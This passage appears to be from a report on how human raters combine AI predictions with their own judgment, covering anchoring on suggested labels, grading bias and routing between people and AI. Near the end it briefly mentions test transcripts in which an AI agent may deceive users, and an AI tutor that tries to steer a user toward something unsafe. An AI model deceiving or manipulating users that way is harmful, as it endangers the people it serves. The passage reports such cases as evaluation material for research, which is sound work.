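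Treating an AI prediction as separate evidence can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on the X-ray puts the chance at 50%. The AI predicts 30%. Compared with the base rate of 10%, this looks like evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence and gives it a weight of 0.26 will raise the estimate to 59%. But the AI's 30% already takes the shadow into account, so it is, if anything, a reason to go below 50%.

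The data show this pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' average estimate, although the best combination of the two opinions would have lowered it. The researchers chose this explanation after seeing the data, but it predicted the harmful cases better than underweighting the AI alone did. The mistakes also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom did better on average with the AI.

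Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist working alone or to the AI alone. If radiologists correctly combined their own opinion with the AI's, many more cases should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

Whether a better AI would solve the problem depends on how much its evidence overlaps with the person's. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who always treats the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence. When the overlap is small, the advice improves the person's decisions despite this mistake. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes the decisions worse, but a sufficiently strong one improves them. When it is high, the best choice is to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

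### When to show a prediction

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) studied a task with much less overlap. People recruited online judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, but the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no internet access. Each correct answer earned 35 cents, and more accurate probabilities raised the chance of winning another $20. The researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities to be calibrated, so about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely were true.

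In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. They did better than the AI when it was unsure, and were right 62% of the time when its probability was 50%. But when the AI was more confident, with a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

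The researchers used these results to decide when to show a prediction, based on how accuracy changed with the displayed probability. People were right about 73% of the time when the display showed 24%, and 79% when it showed 81%. If a tool instead showed the average probability for an equal mix of such statements, it would display about 52%, where people were right only around 62% of the time. A plot of accuracy against displayed probability curved upward across the whole range, so showing the exact probability was best whenever a person made the decision.

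A second stage tested five policies on new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every policy. Under two of the policies, the AI decided a case by itself when it was confident. The table also shows the accuracy of the AI working alone.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | One of three probabilities: low, middle or high | 72.5% |
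| People decide every case | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Only the share of true statements among the rest | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% |
| AI decides every case | – | 73.3% |

Showing people the AI's prediction added 3.5 percentage points when they decided every case. Results from the first stage had suggested a gain of about 6 points, but people who didn't see the prediction did better than expected, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for them. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, showing them its probability added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

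This division of labor suits a developer who wants as many correct labels as possible. It is less suitable if the raters are meant to find the AI's mistakes, because nobody would check the cases where the AI was confident and wrong.

The fact-checkers' weights were 1.6 for their own evidence and 0.8 for the AI's. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, a person's own evidence favors a statement being true by 2:1, and the AI's independent evidence favors it being false by 3:1. The correct probability that the statement is true is 40%. With the estimated weights, the person puts it at 56% and overrules the AI.

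People gave the AI's prediction close to the right weight in this case, and their larger mistake was overconfidence in their own evidence. 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Correcting the excessive weight on their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals such as radiologists may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This is only a guess, because the two groups did very different tasks.

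Giving a prediction too little weight lowers accuracy more as AI improves. The researchers repeated their calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right on 86.4% of statements alone. They predicted that people who saw its probabilities and made every decision would be right on only 83.0%. The best division of labor would send people 13.9% of cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be right on 86.7%. These predictions assume that people would react to a given probability from the newer model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

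### Advice without a probability

Many tools show a verdict instead of a probability. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied how people respond to such verdicts. In each of 160 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then received an AI prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The 377 participants produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

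On average, people moved their estimates 7 percentage points toward the AI's recommendation. They moved most when they had been nearly certain and the AI disagreed, and less when they had been unsure. They hardly moved if they had already leaned far enough the AI's way. This happened when their initial estimate of the chance of being over 21 was about 62% or higher before a "More likely Over 21" recommendation, or about 31% or lower before "More likely Under 21".

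The model with two weights predicts different changes from the ones people made. If a recommendation doubles the odds, it should raise an estimate from 50% to 67%, but from 5% to only about 10%. In the experiment, people near the ends of the scale changed their estimates more than people near the middle when the AI contradicted them. The model also predicts that agreement will make people more confident. Someone at 80% who receives independent support that doubles the odds should go to 89%, yet people in this position usually didn't change their estimate. The results were similar among participants who had learned how often the AI was right, so missing information about its reliability doesn't explain them.

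People may have been right to leave their judgment unchanged when the AI agreed, because both judgments were based on the same photograph. If the AI used only information the person had already considered, its agreement adds no evidence. The experiment didn't measure how much of the information they used was the same, so it can't show whether people ignored useful support or correctly avoided counting the same evidence twice.

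The result suggests that showing only the AI's verdict in a rating tool would mostly affect raters who disagree with it, moving their confident answers toward the middle. This could make ratings less extreme overall while also bringing them closer to the AI's.

### Harsh and lenient errors

The direction of the AI's error can matter too. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. The experiment involved more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026). Each saw work in their own subject, a checklist showing which parts of the answer were correct, and a score of 5 out of 10. The work deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other, based on the checklist. The researchers randomly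 labeled the score as coming from an AI or a human colleague.

The teachers then gave a final grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one. When the original score was too low, the final grade was 22% further off if the teachers thought the score came from an AI. When the original score was too high, whether they thought it came from an AI made no significant difference.

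In the survey, teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most didn't want to use AI for grading. Like the pilots with the false fire warning, they acted differently from what they said. The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect to a strict score making the AI seem rigorous. Teachers who saw the harsh AI score rated the AI higher on ability and responsibility, and these ratings statistically accounted for over half of the effect. But the ratings are weak evidence of the cause, since a teacher who has just accepted a low score may rate the AI more highly to justify that decision.

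The study compared two labels, so the 22% measures the extra influence of the word "AI", not the full influence of the score. A wrong score from a colleague can also anchor people's grades. A group that graded the work without seeing any score would have shown how much the score changed the grades under each label.

An AI that checks other models' answers could make harsh errors, such as marking a correct answer as false. If raters behave like these teachers, they would leave more of those errors uncorrected than if a person had made them, and the model in training would lose credit for good answers. Nobody has tested this on ratings of language models.

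### Why too much weight and too little can both occur

Some of the disagreement comes from which items researchers count. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, and a rater accepts 80% of its answers whether or not they are correct. The rater accepts eight of the ten errors, which looks like automation bias, but also rejects 18 of the 90 correct answers, which looks like neglect. The rater gets 74 questions right, 16 fewer than by copying the AI every time. Researchers who looked only at the AI's errors would find too much reliance, while those who compared the rater's total accuracy with the AI's would find too little.

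Averages can also hide large differences between people or occasions. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed their earlier study, in which people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy moved on average about half as far as Bayes's theorem prescribes. They found that 67% of the reported beliefs hadn't changed, while the rest had moved an average of 95% of the prescribed amount. Some unchanged reports may hide small revisions that people didn't bother to enter. An average weight of one half on an AI's predictions could likewise come from raters who ignore half of them and fully accept the rest. Telling those raters to trust the AI more wouldn't improve the answers where they already trust it too much.

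How much effort people put in when they have an AI prediction depends on the task. The students in the flight simulator relied on the aid to watch gauges that they had little time to check. The fact-checkers took 45 seconds per statement with the prediction and 48 without it. They spent about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%. This barely changed the quality of their own evidence overall, but they became somewhat less able to spot false statements when the AI was confident that these were false. The radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI, and there is no sign that they stopped looking, so their mistakes came from how they combined the AI's opinion with their own.

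Experience with an AI on other tasks also affects how much people trust it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people used one AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher on average, although its actual accuracy differed between tasks. A rater who has seen an AI judge do well on grammar may therefore give it too much weight on medical answers.

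Overlap between the rater's evidence and the AI's is likely to matter most in AI feedback. A rater and an AI judge comparing two chatbot answers have both read the same text, just as the radiologists and their AI had examined the same X-ray. If both favor an answer because of the same confident paragraph, their agreement is little extra evidence that the answer is better. Their agreement is stronger evidence if the rater has checked the paragraph against an outside source, because the rater is then relying on a different kind of evidence.

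Developers can measure whether their own raters give AI predictions too much or too little weight if they have items with known answers. The raters judge each item without the prediction and, some weeks later, with it. Developers then fit a model that predicts the correct answers from the raters' unassisted answers and the AI's predictions, which gives the weight each should get. Fitting the same model to the assisted answers gives the weights the raters used. Questions of taste have no correct answer, so for those developers can estimate only the weights the raters used.

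## Suggested labels and the spread of answers

Some rating tools fill in the answer with a model's prediction instead of just showing it beside the question, and the rater keeps or changes that label. Researchers call this pre-annotation, and it is popular because checking a label seems quicker than choosing one. It also makes raters more susceptible to automation bias and anchoring, since someone who accepts a suggested label may never form their own opinion.

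Suggestions may narrow the spread of raters' answers when a question has several defensible answers. If only one answer is correct, researchers can test whether suggestions bring people closer to it. None of the experiments below involved comparing chatbot answers, so applying their results to preference ratings is an extrapolation. The experiments are closer to safety labeling, where a rater decides whether a category such as "harmful" or "flattering" fits a piece of text.

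### Labeling conversations about vaccination

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used recorded conversations in which New Yorkers talked about COVID-19 and why they did or didn't get vaccinated. Community workers had written a list of 20 labels for the conversations, such as "Employers" for a workplace that influenced a health decision. More than one label could fit a quote, and people could reasonably disagree about which ones did. Each online worker labeled about 20 of 200 quotes, and five workers labeled each quote.

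A control group saw only the quotes. A second group also saw labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 under the heading "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. A fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the answer form. The researchers repeated the second group's test with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston that had their own set of 41 labels. Altogether, 410 people produced more than 7,000 annotations.

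To measure the influence of the suggestions, Schroeder and colleagues calculated what share of the model's labels the raters also gave:

overlap = labels given by both the model and the raters / labels given by the model

The table shows the average overlap with GPT-4 for the New York quotes. The ranges cover the three ways of presenting suggestions.

| Raters who had to give the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
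|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting the labels in advance had the strongest effect on unanimous votes. All five raters gave 38% of the labels GPT-4 suggested. This figure measures how often raters unanimously accepted GPT-4's suggestions, not how often they agreed in general. Llama's suggestions were somewhat less influential, with an overlap of 65% at three of five raters.

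Raters took longer with suggestions. They spent an average of 54 seconds per quote without them, 66 seconds with highlighted labels and about 78 seconds with a list. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time. In the New York experiments, every group with suggestions reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident than the control group.

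Raters also answered two test questions hidden among the quotes. They failed 11.6% of these overall, with no significant difference between groups, so the suggestions didn't seem to make people stop reading. But the researchers had picked test questions that nearly everyone agreed on beforehand, so the failure rate can reveal random clicking but not whether people thought for themselves about the ambiguous quotes.

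Online workers who have just learned a list of labels may be especially easy to influence. In a much smaller study, *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts label interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Without suggestions, the experts agreed with 44% of GPT-4's labels, and GPT-4 found 58% of theirs. With them, these figures rose to 71% and 80%, and the experts' speed rose from 96 to 225 words per minute. The study is too small to explain why the experts saved time when the online workers didn't.

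An earlier stage of the same study, in which the experts decided which topics the interviews contained, shows the narrowing more directly. Two experts received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, mostly kept or merged its entries, and ended up with 12. The two who worked without the list ended up with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which were missing from GPT-4's list, including transportation and academia. The experts rarely applied these five, so suggestions may be most likely to make people miss topics that seldom come up.

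### Grading a model against its own suggestions

Developers often use human labels as an answer key for testing a model. A common score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are in the key, with recall, the share of the key's labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Schroeder and colleagues built each answer key from the labels that at least three of five raters had given, then scored the models against it using F1, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 labels was 0.47 with the control group's key and 0.79 with the key from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The models' labels were the same in both tests, so the whole increase came from changes in the key.

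Asking people to review a model's labels is a circular way to test whether the model is good enough to label data. If people tend to accept the labels they are shown, the model will get a high score whether or not its labels match what those people would have chosen by themselves.

One example is the label "Basing decisions on data", which applies to speakers who considered data, research or evidence when deciding about vaccination. The control group gave it to four quotes, and people who saw GPT-4's list gave it to 19. The published F1 scores for this label, 0.36 and 0.81, let readers work out the other numbers in the table.

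| | Key without suggestions | Key with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes with the label in the key | 4 | 19 |
| Quotes with the label from GPT-4 | 18 | 18 |
| Quotes with the label from both | 4 | 15 |
| Precision | 22% | 83% |
| Recall | 100% | 79% |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

GPT-4 used the label 18 times, and 14 of those uses were mistakes by the control group's key but only three by the other key. The choice of key would also change what a health department concluded about why people got vaccinated. Of the list's three labels for personal motives, this one was the rarest under the control group's key but tied for second with "Getting back to normal" under the other.

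The control group's key isn't necessarily better. A person who has to consider 20 labels for every quote will overlook some, and a suggestion can draw attention to a label that fits. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, reports that people's labels in a large first round were nearly always right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of nine categories, but that people often missed about half of the cases. For example, one person overlooked an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian, and the model flagged it. The final labels came from an expert who reviewed disagreements and analyzed the model's errors, so they may not be fully independent of the model either.

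The two models also agreed with each other more than with the control group. Llama's average F1 against GPT-4's labels was 0.62. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a model may apply a different concept from the one people use. For "Health Education & Support", GPT-4 scored only 0.20 against the control group but 0.76 against people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions may have corrected the raters' understanding of the category or spread GPT-4's misunderstanding of it. We can't tell which from the experiment because no one knows the correct labels.

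### Checking figures that have a correct answer

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, chose a task with correct answers. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table appeared below a suggested figure and a question, such as whether a company's 2020 emissions in a certain category were 533, "according to the AI". The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control which ones were wrong, and modeled the mistakes on those language models had made in earlier work.

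They randomly varied three things. Half the participants had to type the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%. Everyone then saw the same seven suggestions, four of them wrong, and only those seven counted toward the results.

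Having to type in the right figure made people mark fewer suggestions as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work therefore changed the type of mistakes people made more than the number. This is still a worse result for a developer who employs raters to find a model's errors, because the raters miss more of them.

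Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect. The bonus was small and most people couldn't win it. It is more surprising that three wrong answers in a row didn't make people more suspicious. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have had firm views about AI, or may have judged each table on its own. Some may also not have noticed the early errors.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a questionnaire about AI and automation. Those with a more favorable view missed more errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The more skeptical half rejected more suggestions of both kinds. This is a correlation, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign attitudes. More than half of the participants also hadn't taken the questionnaire.

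The skeptics' higher accuracy also depends on how often the AI was wrong. If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong,

accuracy = e × share of errors caught + (1 − e) × share of correct suggestions accepted

Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so the test favored skeptics. Someone who rejected everything would score 57%, and someone who accepted everything would score 43%. Suppose a skeptic catches 70% of errors and accepts 70% of correct suggestions, while a more trusting person catches 60% and accepts 78%. On this test, the skeptic would score 70% and the trusting person 68%. With an AI that is wrong only 10% of the time, the skeptic would still score 70%, but the trusting person would score 76%. The finding that skeptics catch more errors is therefore more likely to carry over to other tasks than the finding that they are more accurate.

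Some errors were much easier to catch than others. People noticed 82% of misspelled figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They noticed only 31% of figures that broke a rule for what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it can't show whether trust in the AI explains that 31%. The harm done by the suggestion depends on how many people would have found the right figure without it. Responses to another table suggest a lack of knowledge. Its suggested figure was correct, so anyone who simply deferred to the AI would have got it right, but only 21% of people accepted it. Seeing why it was correct required knowing about two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

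Because the researchers assigned task setups at random, the design can show how setup affects people who already have a suggestion. Without an unassisted group, it can't show whether suggestions helped or harmed overall, a limitation Beck and colleagues acknowledge. Schroeder's experiment has an unassisted group but no correct answers to check responses against.

### An older experiment with an unassisted group

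Linguists dealt with this problem long before chatbots. To train and test programs that analyze grammar, they need sentences labeled with each word's part of speech and its relation to other words. In most projects, a program labeled the sentences first and people then corrected its labels. Researchers on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of labeled English text, reported in 1993 that this was faster, more consistent and more accurate than labeling from scratch.

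In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested this with five trained students and 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student wrote the labels from scratch and another reviewed them. Two others each corrected the output of a different program, Turbo or RBG, without being told where it came from. This produced three answer keys. The table shows the share of words that each program linked to the right word with the right relation, measured against each key.

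| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two programs score equally well on the human key, but each beats the other by 3 to 4 points on the key made from its own output. A team that used a key made from one program's output to choose between them would pick that program.

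The fifth student then compared the keys wherever they differed, without knowing which was which. On questions of grammatical relations, this judge preferred the human key 58% to 64% of the time, so the corrected output was somewhat worse. This may be partly because two people had worked on each sentence of the human key and only one on each sentence of the others. Most of the harm came from answers that only one program had given and a reviewer had let through. For these, the preference for the human key was about 80%, compared with 52% to 58% when both programs had given the same answer. Berzak and colleagues therefore propose that people review answers where several programs agree and label everything else from scratch.

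### What higher agreement can mean

Teams often judge label quality by how well the raters agree. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a paper on using language models to label emotions in text, two people reviewed a model's labels for 40 passages. They agreed with each other, and with the model, 70% to 80% of the time. When they worked without the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to reviewing the model's labels for the next 160 passages.

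But agreement can rise a lot without anyone learning more about the text. Suppose half of all raters would give a quote a certain label when working alone. The chance that five raters all give it is 0.5⁵, or 3%. If that label is now suggested to them, and each rater accepts it without thinking 60% of the time and otherwise decides as before, each gives it with a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The chance that all five give it rises to 0.8⁵, or 33%.

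Copying is only one possible explanation. Raters may also make fewer slips, because the suggestions help them notice labels they would otherwise have missed but agree with. Or they may learn a new understanding of the category from the suggestions and then apply it on their own. These explanations predict different results if the model's labels differ systematically from those people would choose alone.

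| Reason for higher agreement | Agreement with careful unassisted raters | When suggestions stop |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | Rises | Slips return |
| Copied answers | Doesn't rise | Answers move away from the model's |
| Changed understanding | Doesn't rise | Answers stay close to the model's |

An experiment with experts in medicine and teaching allows both comparisons. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019), nine experts marked the steps of reasoning in students' written diagnoses, such as forming a hypothesis or weighing evidence. All nine first did this without help. Five then received suggestions from a model and were told to accept only what they would have marked anyway. The other four never received any suggestions.

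The suggestions had a much smaller effect than in Schroeder's experiment. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts with suggestions agreed with the model by about 0.1 more than the others did. They also sped up more, by 35% in medicine and 20% in teaching, compared with 21% and 11% for the others. Schulz and colleagues call the bias negligible. Their experts had years of training, practice at the task and a warning not to accept too many suggestions, any of which could have reduced the bias. The model was also fairly weak, and the experts accepted only a little over half of its suggestions.

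In teaching, the two groups began with almost the same internal agreement, 0.64 and 0.65. Over the later rounds, agreement averaged 0.75 among experts who received suggestions and 0.69 among those who didn't, but it was 0.68 between members of different groups. If the suggestions had mainly reduced noise, experts who received them should also have agreed more with the other group. The extra agreement stayed within the group that received suggestions, which fits copying or a changed understanding better than reduced noise.

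The two fields differed after the suggestions stopped. In the next round, the teaching experts who had received suggestions were only 0.02 closer to the model than their colleagues, which suggests that they had been copying. The medical experts who had received them were still 0.07 closer, and before the experiment they had been slightly further from the model than their colleagues, so they may have adopted some of the model's way of reading the texts. Each group had only two or three people, so one person's habits could produce either result.

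The vaccination study offers a weaker hint. Judging by the numbers for "Basing decisions on data", people who saw suggestions gave this label to four quotes for which GPT-4 hadn't suggested it. The control group hadn't given it to any of these quotes either, so neither copying nor a reminder of the control group's answers explains the four cases. Perhaps seeing the label suggested elsewhere broadened people's idea of what counts as data. But each person saw only about 20 quotes, and four cases could be chance.

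Low agreement is also hard to interpret. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight members of a research group checked predictions about future research against published papers without seeing an AI judge's verdicts. Their agreement with one another was barely above chance (0.135 on a similar scale), although only 30 items had more than one rater. The raters had received brief instructions, while the judge had detailed criteria with examples. Labels made without suggestions are independent of the model, but they may not be a good standard for checking it if the instructions are vague.

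To separate noise from the influence of a particular model, a developer could give two groups of raters suggestions from different models. If suggestions only help people avoid slips, raters should agree across groups as much as within them. If raters copy the suggestions, each group's answers will move toward those of its own model. In the grammar experiment, which was close to this test, each program's score rose 2 to 3 points when people had corrected the other program's output, and about 6 to 7 points when they had corrected its own. Mistakes shared by both programs, or fewer slips by the people correcting them, could explain the smaller gain, but neither can explain the additional 4 points.

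## Which parts of an AI assistant's work help a rater

A suggested label contains only the AI's conclusion. Before suggesting one, an AI fact-checker may search the web, pick out quotations, reason about them and estimate its confidence. A rating tool can show raters any of this work, with or without the label.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI assistant's work help a rater. They took 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's replies to real users and asked people whether each was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already labeled every sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

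The AI assistant, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, followed five steps. It split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes from the results, explained whether each claim was accurate, and gave an overall judgment.

### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common judgment. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that produced that judgment. If 20 of the 33 remaining runs produced "accurate", the judgment was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

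Routing by confidence is the division of labor that Agarwal and colleagues tested on Wikipedia statements, in which people judge only the items where the AI's confidence doesn't exceed a threshold. If a share s of all items goes to people,

gain over the AI alone = s × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy)

with both accuracies measured only on the items that people judge. The AI can therefore be much better overall and still benefit from human help, as long as people do better on the items where it is unsure.

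In the first wave of the study, 475 online workers rated the whole set without help. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, majority votes were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. These sentences made up 14.6% of the set, so using majority votes for them and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points (0.146 × 10.8), to 89.3%.

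Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to report the result, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new sentences. A range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### Nine displays and a group without one

The second wave tested what to show the people who judge the uncertain items. The assistant is less accurate than these raters. There were ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One worked without the assistant, eight saw different selections from its output, and one saw two full outputs with arguments for opposite judgments. The assisted groups read several warnings that the information could be misleading.

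The selections drew on five kinds of information:

- Search results were the AI's queries, with links and short extracts.
- Evidence was the list of quotes that the AI had selected, always shown together with the search results.
- Reasoning was the list of claims, with an explanation of whether the evidence supported each one.
- The judgment was the AI's verdict, "accurate" or "inaccurate".
- Confidence was a word and a percentage, such as "low (65%)".

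Only one display significantly raised accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. People who saw the search results and evidence were right 73.3% of the time, against 67.3% for people without help. (One figure caption in the paper puts the unassisted group at 69.3%, but the appendices give 67.3%, and only that number fits the breakdown below.)

To see why the other displays didn't help, the researchers measured two kinds of mistake:

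over-reliance = error rate with the display − error rate without it, on items the AI gets wrong

under-reliance = error rate with the display, on items the AI gets right

In the table, "higher" and "lower" mark significant differences from the unassisted group. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
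|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no clear change) | 73.3% (higher) |
| Judgment | higher | no clear change | no clear change |
| Judgment and confidence | higher | lower | no clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning | higher | no clear change | no clear change |
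| Evidence, reasoning and judgment | 86% (higher) | about 45% (lower) | 69.8% (no clear change) |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgment and confidence | 84% (higher) | lower | no clear change |
| Two opposing outputs | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% (no clear change) |

Search results alone made no difference to people's accuracy, although people who saw only these spent the longest on each sentence. Accuracy improved when the AI also selected the relevant quotes. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgment helped even more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell by about 16 points compared with working alone.

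Raters followed the AI's wrong judgments even when they could see from its confidence scores that it was unsure. Every score on these items was between 50% and 62%. Showing a judgment alone did no significant harm, perhaps because raters saw no argument supporting it.

By the two definitions, showing evidence alone produced no over-reliance (−2.5 points) and 20.7% under-reliance. Showing evidence, reasoning and judgment together produced about 16 points of over-reliance and 14% under-reliance. The baseline for the under-reliance figures is 28.7%, the error rate on items the assistant got right among people who never saw it and so couldn't under-rely on it.

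These numbers also allow a rough estimate of when a fuller display would help more than it harms. If the AI is right on a share p of the items, raters who see evidence score 64 + 15.3p percent, and raters who also see the reasoning and judgment score about 45 + 41p percent. The fuller display is better once p exceeds about 74%, but the AI alone scores 100p percent, which is higher than either display once p exceeds about 76%. Showing everything is therefore the best option only between about 74% and 76%. Above that range, the developer would get more accurate answers by using the AI's judgment without raters. This estimate assumes that raters would respond in the same way to other items, which would often be easier.

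The advantage of evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. Evidence was significantly better than the judgment with confidence and the two opposing outputs, but not the other displays. Its improvement over no assistance had a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine displays had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one p-value this low.

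In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the items the AI got wrong, but did not raise their overall accuracy. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgment over-relied on them with or without the bonus.

### Practiced raters

Jain and colleagues also combined evidence with routing, in which people judge the sentences the AI is uncertain about and the AI judges the rest. They collected more ratings from 264 people who saw search results and evidence. The raters' majority votes were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Overall accuracy was 89.3% when unassisted people judged the uncertain sentences and 87.7% when the AI judged every sentence.

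Part of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice rather than the evidence display. The unassisted ratings came from the first wave, and people who had already done the task could return for the later experiment.

Practice may have made raters more accurate. The raters in the final wave came from the same pool, and by then many had experience with this task or similar ones. Without help, their individual ratings were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% of the time on the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

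The assistant's evidence did not significantly improve these raters' accuracy. The full display, which included the assistant's judgment and confidence, lowered their accuracy on uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. With routing and majority votes, overall accuracy was 90.3% without assistance, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full display.

Participants could join more than one experiment in this wave, so habits from one display may have carried over to another. But a developer's regular raters are probably more like these participants than like the newcomers in the earlier waves. A display that helps in a one-day trial may be useless or harmful a few months later, and a developer would notice only by continuing to test some raters without it.

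### The same approach on nine datasets

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these results extend beyond fact-checking. The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets, including web research, long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI agent might be deceiving someone. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, answered 98.3% of one dataset correctly, so the researchers left that dataset out of the routing tests.

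On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and majority votes of unassisted people were right 49.9% of the time. The best method for routing questions between the AI and people reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that the study was far too small to distinguish from zero. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify them. On the deception transcripts, its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

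The type of question might be a better guide. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor tried to get a user to do something unsafe. People caught social manipulation that GPT-5-mini missed, such as steering the conversation toward a researcher's email address. GPT-5-mini caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links presented as study material. Xu and colleagues found this pattern by reading the disagreements afterwards, so it still needs to be tested on new transcripts.

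The researchers then tried two kinds of assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident. The test set had 122 of these questions. In the first kind, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The accuracy of majority votes rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

| | Unassisted people | With the two likeliest answers | Change (95% confidence interval) |
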